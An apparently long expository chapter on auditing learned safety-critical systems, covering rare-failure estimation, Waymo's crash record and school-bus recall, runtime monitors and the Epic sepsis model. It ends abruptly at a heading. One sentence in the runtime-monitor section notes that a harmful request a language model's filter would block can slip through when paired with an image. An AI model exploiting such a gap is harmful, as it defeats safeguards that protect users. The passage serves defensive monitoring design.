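Developers who know the tests can train for them. Before the demonstration in Florida, Daedalean's team collected new data in the area specifically for those flights, including 25 approaches to one of the test runways. The flights to the two unseen runways at Vero Beach are therefore better evidence of how well the system would guide aircraft at other airports.

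The usual remedy is to keep the test data from the developers. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend this and, like the National Academies, would ideally have a separate team build the test set. They did not do so in this project because of the time and cost, and used validation data instead. They estimate that a million pictures would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view and about six weeks of work by 20 annotators.

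A hidden test also becomes less reliable as developers reuse it. Suppose that 20 versions of a system would each pass 90% of cases in the long run, and that the developers try all of them on the same 100 hidden cases. If the results are independent, luck alone will give the best version a score of about 95% or 96%. For this reason, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, allows developers to evaluate several models on the test set only under careful control. Its process ends with an independent check that the developers used the data correctly.

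Keeping test cases secret makes mistakes in them harder to find. In one of the extractor's largest apparent errors, the network was right and an annotator had marked the picture wrongly. Independent reviewers therefore need access to the hidden cases, and the auditor can publish old cases once new ones replace them.

Incidents are a good source of new test cases. After the flight past the river, an auditor could add pictures of rivers, canals and straight roads with bridges at various spacings, seen from several heights and directions. Adding only the original picture would let developers fix that one case without fixing the underlying weakness. Even a broad set of new cases is added only after the failure, and once developers have trained on similar pictures, a pass mainly shows that the old fault has not returned.

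## Estimating how often rare failures occur

Stress tests can show that a landing system may mistake a river for a runway, but not whether it does so once in a hundred approaches or once in a million. The failure rate in these tests is not a reliable estimate of the rate in service, because the testers deliberately chose difficult conditions. Estimating the rate in service requires a simulator that produces each condition as often as it occurs in reality, or records of the system in operation.

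### Random runs and weighted runs

The simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, randomly samples wind, light and traffic conditions at realistic frequencies, runs the system in them and counts the failures. If the probability of failure is p, then n runs produce about np failures, give or take about √(np), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). Reducing the error to 10% requires about 100 failures, which for a one-in-a-million failure means about 100 million runs. If each run takes a minute of computing, that is about 190 years on one machine, or ten weeks on 1,000.

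Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws the conditions x from a proposal distribution q, which favours dangerous conditions, instead of from the realistic distribution π. The estimate is

p ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) π(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I(x) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. If the proposal makes a condition 1,000 times as likely as it really is, a failure in that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure.

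Suppose a simulated aircraft misses the runway whenever a gust from the right exceeds 4.75 standard deviations. If gusts follow a bell curve, this happens about once in a million approaches. If the tester instead draws gusts from a bell curve centred on 4.75, about half of the runs fail, and the tester counts each one as, on average, two millionths of a failure to correct for the oversampling. About 540 of these runs give the same 10% error as 100 million runs with gusts drawn from the original curve.

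But a poor proposal can be badly misleading. Suppose that gusts from the left beyond 4.5 standard deviations also cause a miss, bringing the true probability of a miss to 4.4 in a million. A proposal centred on strong gusts from the right almost never produces a strong gust from the left. The 540 runs would still give an estimate of about one in a million, with a small calculated error and no sign that anything is missing. If a strong left gust did occur in the runs, its weight would be more than 100 trillion, making the estimate absurdly large. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to harmful outputs from language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

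According to *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025), the proposal formally only needs to be able to produce every failure that the realistic distribution can. The bell curve in the example meets this condition because it gives every gust some chance, but it still misses most of the failures in practice. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in their true proportions, but the tester would need to know the failure rate being estimated to construct it.

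Testers therefore approximate it. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) combines several simple distributions, which can cover different kinds of failure, and tests the combination on a simulated system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes another method, subset simulation, which estimates the probability of failure in stages. A tester might first estimate how often the height error exceeds 3 metres, then how often errors above 3 metres exceed 4, and so on up to 8. If each of the six stages has a probability of one in ten, the probabilities multiply to one in a million, and the tester never has to estimate a rare event directly. Subset simulation can also miss a kind of failure that doesn't develop through those stages.

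### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. A search program controls the random disturbances at each time step, such as sensor noise or another pilot's manoeuvre. Its score for each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, with a heavy penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely path to failure gets the highest total score. For example, three disturbances that each have a one in ten probability score higher than a single disturbance with a one in 10,000 probability. The program learns by trial and error which disturbances to choose, using reinforcement learning.

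*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the setup. The failure is a near mid-air collision, which requires two aircraft to come within 100 feet of each other vertically, and the simulated encounters involve two or three aircraft. The simulator's models of the sensors, aircraft and pilots are too complicated to control one by one, so the search program chooses the seeds of the simulator's random number generators and learns which ones lead to a near mid-air collision.

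A search for failures produces a scenario that engineers can replay and study, but not a failure rate. The most likely path to a collision might have a probability of one in a billion, but if 10,000 other paths are about as likely, the total is about one in 100,000. A search that finds no collision doesn't put an upper bound on the rate either, because its runs are not a random sample of flights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) makes the same distinction between falsification, which looks for individual failures, and methods that estimate their probability. The two work well together because testers can use the failures a search finds to choose which scenarios the importance-sampling proposal distribution should cover.

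### Measuring the simulator's error

All of these methods estimate failure rates in the simulator, and their stated errors don't account for differences between the simulator and the real world. If real gusts in the example above vary 10% more than the simulated ones, a miss from the right is almost eight times as likely. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

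Engineers can measure some of this error by comparing the simulator's inputs with field records. About 400 independent gust measurements would usually be enough to reveal a 10% difference in spread. Engineers can also run the simulator under the conditions of a recorded flight and compare its output with the recording. Across many flights, the auditor can calculate the bias and spread of the differences, for example in height error, and add them to the uncertainty of the estimate.

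Simulated rates of rare failures are hard to check against field records, which contain few or no such failures. The best substitute is a related event that happens more often. For collision avoidance, engineers already track how often the system reverses its advice, telling a pilot to manoeuvre one way and then the other. If the simulator predicts 12 reversals for a period in which real aircraft had 30, its estimate of the collision rate deserves little trust. A close match is encouraging, but the auditor is still extrapolating from ordinary flights to extreme ones.

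Flight tests supply such data. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes two kinds. In developmental tests, crews fly scripted encounters in controlled airspace. These tests can expose faults in the design and the test methods, but they are not meant to show that the system meets its safety requirements. In an operational evaluation, ordinary airline pilots use a mature system in real traffic. The evaluation of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, lasted nine months and covered the United States. A single aircraft flying round the clock would accumulate about 6,600 hours in that time, which is very little evidence about rare failures.

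### What a record without failures can support

If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n. For 6,600 hours without a failure, the bound is one failure per 2,200 hours. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two, to about 6.3/n.

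Counting independent trials is harder than applying the formula. Daedalean's landing system takes 21,600 pictures an hour, but its errors stay correlated for about 18 pictures, so an hour contains at most 1,200 independent trials. Even those are not fully independent, because they share a runway and the weather. The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the system will operate, so a thousand approaches on clear days can't support a claim about how often it fails at dusk.

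Regulators expect a catastrophic failure in an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still need 340 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that testing cannot establish such rates. They also rejected the popular workaround of running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. Multiplying is valid only if the programs fail independently, but in experiments, separately written programs often failed on the same inputs.

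Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a system's record implies about its future. If nothing else is known about the system and every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A system with a clean record of 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of completing the next 1,000 without a failure. Much software apparently is reliable enough for an airliner, but confidence in its reliability has to come from evidence other than a count of failure-free hours.

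In 2016, Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

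### Adding what the auditor already knows

The 3/n rule leaves out everything known before the first trial, such as design reviews, the record of an earlier version or a proof about one component. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence, but only if the auditor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people can do that without inventing some of the details, and the estimate may depend heavily on them.

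Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood helped to develop, requires much less. The auditor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most some low value a. The method then considers every complete set of probabilities consistent with that statement and uses the most pessimistic one. For a record without failures, this puts 90% of the probability exactly at a and the remaining 10% just above the target rate b, where a bad system is hardest to detect. If θ is the auditor's initial confidence, then after n miles without a failure the confidence that the rate is at most b is at least

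θ·exp(−an) / (θ·exp(−an) + (1 − θ)·exp(−bn)).

If b is Kalra and Paddock's target and a is a tenth of it, then with θ at 90% the fleet needs about 76 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, instead of 275 million. With θ at 50% it needs about 300 million, so a weak initial belief doesn't reduce the mileage required. The reduction in the first case is less impressive than it looks, because the 76 million miles only raise the auditor's confidence from 90% to 95%, and anyone who doubts the initial 90% has good reason to doubt the result.

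The auditor's statement allows for a failure rate of exactly zero, and the most pessimistic reading assigns the whole 90% to that rate. A single death rules that rate out, so the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. To get a useful answer after a failure, the auditor must also state the lowest believable rate, which for most systems is a guess.

### Waymo's record

The largest public record of a learned system in a safety-critical task comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes on those miles with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

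The table shows the main results. The expected and actual numbers in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals based on the counts, with the human benchmark treated as known.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
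| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| One vehicle runs into another from behind, with injury | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| Head-on, with airbag | 13 | 9 | Not significant | 31% increase to 68% reduction |

Waymo's cars had fewer secondary crashes with an airbag deployment than expected (19 against 30), but Waymo doesn't mark that difference as significant either. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious injuries for both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it recorded none in either city. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles give a 3/n bound of 0.04 per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles give a bound of 0.35, which is above the benchmark of 0.22, so its record there is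 compatible with a fleet no safer than human drivers.

Waymo's total mileage is now within 2% of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths. But their figure assumes no deaths and uses a national death rate that includes freeways, whereas Waymo's comparison covers surface streets. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it reports them only together with serious injuries.

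### How much depends on the benchmark

The intervals in the table cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the benchmark, which may be larger. The benchmark comes from police reports, and people don't report every crash. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it multiplies the human rate by about 1.5. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%, and the headline figure in Waymo's September 2026 announcement, at least 841 people who avoided injury, would fall to about 513. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments, so if anything those comparisons understate its advantage.

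Waymo's method is careful in other respects. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower rate would make them look about twice as dangerous as they are. The method also weights the human crash rate towards the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. But the company chose which results to feature. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), it refocused its data page on the most severe outcomes in June 2025. Waymo argues that these matter more for safety, and it still offers the figures for minor crashes as a download.

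The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has provided an outside check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's cars without a driver had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. The rate was 0.32 times that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. The injury-crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

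Many of the preprint's finer-grained results are inconclusive. Its rates for pedestrian, cyclist and motorcyclist crashes are based on only one pedestrian crash, three cyclist crashes and one motorcyclist crash. For cyclists the ratio was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the data are compatible with far fewer crashes or far more. There were no deaths, but at the human rate that Teoh and colleagues measured, 50 million miles would involve only about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet of average human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

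Results from San Francisco show how much the choice of human benchmark matters. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate there only 35% below that of human drivers, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two comparisons use different outcomes, but they also use different benchmarks. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Unreported crashes account for a factor of about 1.5 in that gap. Much of the rest is probably geography, because Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis work. Waymo's choice seems fairer for a taxi service, but "90%, statistically significant" doesn't show how much the result depends on that choice.

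Both comparisons also depend on Waymo for the mileage, which no national rule requires companies to publish. Teoh and colleagues point out that 31 of the 64 cars were empty when they crashed, which is another source of bias because there were fewer people to hurt. This cannot explain the fall in airbag deployments, since Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports further criticism. Some critics object that the average human driver is a weak benchmark, because it includes old cars and distracted people, and that the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The second claim is hard to sustain because, by Waymo's account, such braking halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. Those are about a quarter of the total, so it would prevent only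 about an eighth of all crashes. Waymo also cites research with the insurer Swiss Re that found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in recent models. The first objection is stronger, because outperforming a population that includes drunk drivers doesn't make a car safe, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge.

Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures. An 82% reduction can coexist with a specific, repeated fault, such as Waymo's failures to stop for school buses. Raw crash counts mislead in the other direction because they include very minor collisions. Infobae reports 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records, but Waymo calculates that in 41% of its reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour.

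There is good evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they have operated. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale", and he considers current federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

### When the conditions or the software change

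A measured failure rate is an average over the conditions in which the system operated. Suppose a fleet has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles on dry roads and would have 10 on snow. If it has driven only on dry roads, its measured rate is 0.5. If it moves to a city where a tenth of the miles are on snow and the rest on dry roads, its rate rises to 1.45, although the cars have not changed. An auditor can recalculate the average for a new mix of conditions, but only with separate data for each condition.

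Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to future locations. Waymo says that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, but in July 2026 it announced that it would soon begin driverless operation in Denver, which gets plenty of snow. The comparison also does not cover freeways, and Waymo plans to start driverless freeway tests in Dallas. It intends to open services in London and Singapore, where people drive on the left.

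Updates are a more frequent problem, because a safety record describes only the software version that produced it. D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained copies of an image classifier can behave differently under stress even when their average scores are equal. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, since dividing them would leave too few crashes for each release. Comparing its latest figures with the previous ones, which ran to March 2026, gives a rough picture of recent performance. In the following three months, its cars drove 50.7 million miles and had about 27 injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. The newer software may be better, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

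Waymo says it evaluates every release against set criteria before putting it on the road and uses the crash record as a check afterwards. At the recent pace of 3.9 million miles a week, a new release would need almost four weeks without a serious-injury crash before the 3/n bound fell below the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. The same check for fatal crashes, using the human rate in the IIHS data, would take about eight months. If an auditor were already 90% confident that the release had a tenth of the human rate of serious-injury crashes, conservative Bayesian inference would give 95% confidence that its rate was below the human benchmark after about a week without such a crash. The initial 90% confidence would have to come from tests on the new version, because the old version's miles count as evidence only if someone shows that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

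## Monitoring after release and learning from incidents

Some evidence about a system exists only once people use it. Testers can guess before release how often dirt will cover a lens, how nurses will react to the fiftieth alarm of a shift and what the next update will break. Logs, complaints and incident reports show what happens in use. Crash records build up slowly, so engineers also watch for problems that have not yet hurt anyone. They check individual inputs and outputs as they arrive and look for gradual changes across thousands of cases.

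### Runtime monitors

Nobody knows the right answer while a system is running, so a runtime monitor has to measure a stand-in for correctness and compare it with an acceptable range.

An input monitor estimates whether an input resembles the training data. The simplest version raises an alarm when the network's highest class probability is low. Others compare the values the input produces in a late layer with those the training examples produced, and raise an alarm if even the nearest example is far away. Cima and colleagues consider such a check essential for any performance guarantee on new data, since the guarantee assumes the data come from the expected distribution.

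An output monitor detects implausible answers. For example, if an aircraft is landing at 60 metres a second and its camera takes six pictures a second, the aircraft moves 10 metres between pictures, so two successive position estimates 80 metres apart cannot both be right. Engineers can also check physical quantities, such as speed or the dose of a drug, against fixed limits, independently of the network.

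Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, recommend listing every path that data take through the system and placing monitors wherever a failure could break a requirement. If one network feeds another, the data passed between them also need checking, because the first network's mistakes will carry over into the second. Some inputs need to be monitored together, because a harmful request that a language model's filter would normally block can get through when paired with a certain image.

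The developers then have to test the monitor. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that this is easier than testing the network, because a monitor outputs only yes or no and testers can feed it inputs they have altered. But such a test shows only that the monitor detects the alterations. The network may handle many altered inputs correctly and fail on inputs that look normal.

Published detection rates for unfamiliar inputs depend heavily on the test. Liang, Li and Srikant (2018), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and showed it pictures from a different collection. With false alarms on 5% of familiar pictures, checking the network's confidence detected 65% of the unfamiliar ones, and an improved score detected 96%. Subtler differences are harder to detect. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark by Zhang, Yang and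 colleagues (2023), one of the stronger methods rated an unfamiliar picture as more unusual than a familiar one 96% of the time when the two collections differed greatly, but 78% of the time when they were similar. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when dangerous inputs are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 inputs are dangerous, and that a monitor detects 95% of those and raises a false alarm on 2% of the rest. The monitor raises 9 or 10 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 20 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

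Operators who find nothing wrong 20 times in a row will probably respond more slowly to the next alarm. If the monitor triggers a fallback automatically, the system makes 200 unnecessary emergency stops. Engineers can require two alarms in a row before any response. If the monitor's errors were independent, this would cut the false alarms to about four and the detection rate to 90%, but the errors are rarely independent. An auditor should therefore ask for both the detection rate and the number of false alarms per hour in service.

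### Handing over to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance pairs a complex controller, which may be a neural network, with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor calculates how close the system is to a state from which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe, and switches to that controller just before the system gets there.

For a car approaching an obstacle, the simple controller might just brake. At speed v, with a switching delay τ and a deceleration a, the car needs vτ + v²/(2a) to stop. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 3 + 18.75, or about 21.8 metres. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor has to hand over control when the measured distance is 23.8 metres.

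VerSAILLE, the method for proving that a closed loop stays safe indefinitely, requires a proof that the network respects such limits. Runtime assurance enforces them during operation, so nobody has to verify the network. The proof still depends on assumptions about the sensor and the road. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, starting the handover to the simple controller 23.8 metres from the obstacle means the car will hit it at about 10 metres per second. Handing over much earlier would prevent this, but the simple controller would then interrupt many safe drives.

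The fallback also has to be safe where it is used. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's taxis stopped and blocked other cars during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because they could not handle the dark traffic lights. Stopping is sensible for one car in that situation, but many cars stopping at once can obstruct a city in an emergency.

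### Detecting drift without labels

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between the inputs and the right answers. If the right answers arrive quickly, engineers can track the error rate, but in many tasks the answers arrive months later or never.

Engineers can compare recent inputs, such as patients' ages or the share of missing blood tests, with those from the period of the last audit. With a lot of data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, so the alarm threshold should reflect how large a change would matter. They can also track the share of patients who trigger an alert. If there are 1,000 patients a day and 9% normally trigger one, chance moves that share by about one percentage point, so a jump to 15% is obvious the same day.

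Neither check measures accuracy. A model's confidence gives a rough estimate of it, since about 800 of 1,000 answers given with 80% confidence should be right. But the estimate fails if the model stays confident while the correct answers change, for example when a hospital starts treating a disease differently.

To measure accuracy directly, reviewers can label a random sample. If the true accuracy is 90%, they can estimate it to within about three percentage points by checking 400 cases. A sample of that size will probably miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases, so for rare failures reviewers can use importance sampling and label more of the suspicious cases.

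The system's own actions can corrupt the labels too. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. A model that prevents harm may then look worse each year, and retraining on those records could train it not to flag the patients who benefit most from its alerts.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic's figures implied that a patient with sepsis would get a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time.

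*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluates Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model scored a stay with sepsis higher than a stay without it only 63% of the time. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it detected 33% of the sepsis cases and raised a false alarm in 17% of the other stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the group an early warning is meant to help.

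Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. With a different threshold, the model could have caught more cases or produced fewer false alarms, but not both, because the threshold does not change how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from the rest.

When the pandemic changed the mix of patients in spring 2020, daily alerts from the sepsis model rose by 43% across 24 hospitals, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Covid-19 causes some of the same symptoms as sepsis, and the patients were also sicker on average, so the count alone cannot show how many of the extra alerts were false. Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because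 of spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021).

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later Michigan study of 77,582 hospital stays, examined when the model gave its warnings. When the researchers counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the model ranked patients correctly 62% of the time. When they also removed scores from after doctors had begun tests or treatment for sepsis, the figure fell to 47%, slightly worse than guessing. The model may have been relying on orders that doctors entered because they already suspected sepsis.

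In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had changed the model's input data and its definition of sepsis, and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Michigan's results concern the older version, so they do not show how well the new one works. Local training should make the model fit each hospital better, but each hospital then has a different model that needs its own validation.

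### Waymo and school buses

In the United States, drivers must not pass a school bus that has stopped with its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front, close to children who were getting off. A local television station aired video of the event (WBHM, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

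In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the software could now classify a car waiting for a bus as obstructing it and make the car drive on. Neither the feature nor the new prediction method was dangerous alone, so tests of the new method by itself could easily have missed the problem.

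Waymo's monitoring recorded a car slowing to 5 miles an hour and then passing a bus on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while analysing an increase in such events. Waymo installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of the software in 3,067 cars on 10 December. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

Austin's school district had better evidence than most cities because it had cameras on all 519 of its buses. By mid-January 2026, the cameras had recorded 24 violations by Waymo's cars, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district counted from August, but Waymo did not deploy the faulty release widely until mid-September, so some of the violations may have had another cause.

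### Whether the software fix worked

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district counted five violations after Waymo announced the fix on 5 November. These are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, but Fox 7 Austin lists four later violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The rate did not clearly fall, with four violations in about five weeks that included the Christmas holidays, compared with 20 in the preceding 16 weeks.

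The January violation shows how a fallback can fail even when the software requests help. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus. A software change that only made cars wait for buses would not have prevented this violation, because a person supplied the wrong information.

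The Board opened its investigation on 23 January. It cannot order Waymo to do anything, but companies usually adopt its recommendations. As of its March report, the Board was still determining the cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency did so because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. This is strong evidence that the fix did not end the violations, but it does not show that they became more frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and Waymo's weekly mileage has almost doubled since.

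According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. As of November, NHTSA had not ruled on the fix.

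### Why the crash figures missed the fault

When Fox 7 Austin asked about the violations, Waymo said that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that figure is correct, it gives no information about the fault, because none of the violations caused a collision.

The fault would have been hard to see in crash data even if it had hurt someone. The 12 citations span about seven weeks, in which Waymo's cars drove roughly 15 million miles, a rate of 0.8 citations per million miles. If one in 100 such violations injured a child, Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes would rise by only about 1%. Crashes of this type are rare among human drivers too. NHTSA counts 36 children nationwide who were struck and killed by other vehicles near school buses from 2014 to 2023.

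A more useful measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car waited until the stop arm retracted, calculated for each software release. Waymo evidently tracked something similar, since it noticed the increase. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026), so a large change would show up within days or weeks.

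A software fault also persists in every car that runs the software until engineers correct it, whereas a citation can change a human driver's behaviour. Austin's school district had issued more than 7,000 citations to all drivers, and about 98% of those who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with these drivers is somewhat unfair, because the district treats the fleet as one driver even though it meets far more buses than any person does.

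### When to audit again

An update should trigger a new audit even if it changes only one component. The August release changed Waymo's prediction software and caused a failure in a feature that had worked before, so testers need to rerun the stress tests for the whole task. Changes outside the model, such as a new question for remote assistants or a different alert threshold in a hospital, should also trigger an audit.

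A **new operating domain** might be a city with snow or a hospital with different patients. Narrowing the domain also needs to be checked. According to NHTSA, Waymo found that its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. An auditor would have to check that the cars recognise the new limits and stop safely when rain begins during a trip.

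The auditor should set an alarm threshold before release. Suppose a fleet has 5,000 school bus encounters a week and its operator has accepted one failure a week. If failures are independent, chance alone would produce five or more at that rate in only about one week in 270, so a threshold of five would rarely trigger an unnecessary audit. If the true rate rose to five a week, failures would reach the threshold in 56% of weeks, and the auditor would usually detect the problem within two weeks.

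An incident that reveals a failure that could recur should trigger an audit, even if nobody is hurt. The operator may also have to stop the affected activity in the meantime. According to NHTSA, after events in construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had identified and addressed the causes, and it began to resume on 25 June 2026, nine days after it started installing new software.

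After an incident, an audit should end only when evidence from operation shows that the fix works. For example, suppose a fix is meant to keep self-driving cars from passing stopped school buses. Under the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the cars still do this in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters requires 30,000 independent encounters without a failure, which would take six weeks at 5,000 encounters a week. Someone has to check each encounter, because counting citations would miss violations involving buses without cameras.

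## Who carries out the audit, and what they are allowed to see

The person who checks 30,000 school bus encounters could work for the taxi company, a firm it hired, or a regulator. The videos would be the same in each case, but readers would want to know whether that person saw all of them and was free to report a failure.

Suppose one system in five has a serious fault, and tests find such a fault 90% of the time. If the tester always publishes the results, a system with a clean report still has about a 2.4% chance of having the fault. If the tester's employer suppresses half of the bad results, that chance rises to about 12%, even though the tests are just as good.

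### Four kinds of auditor

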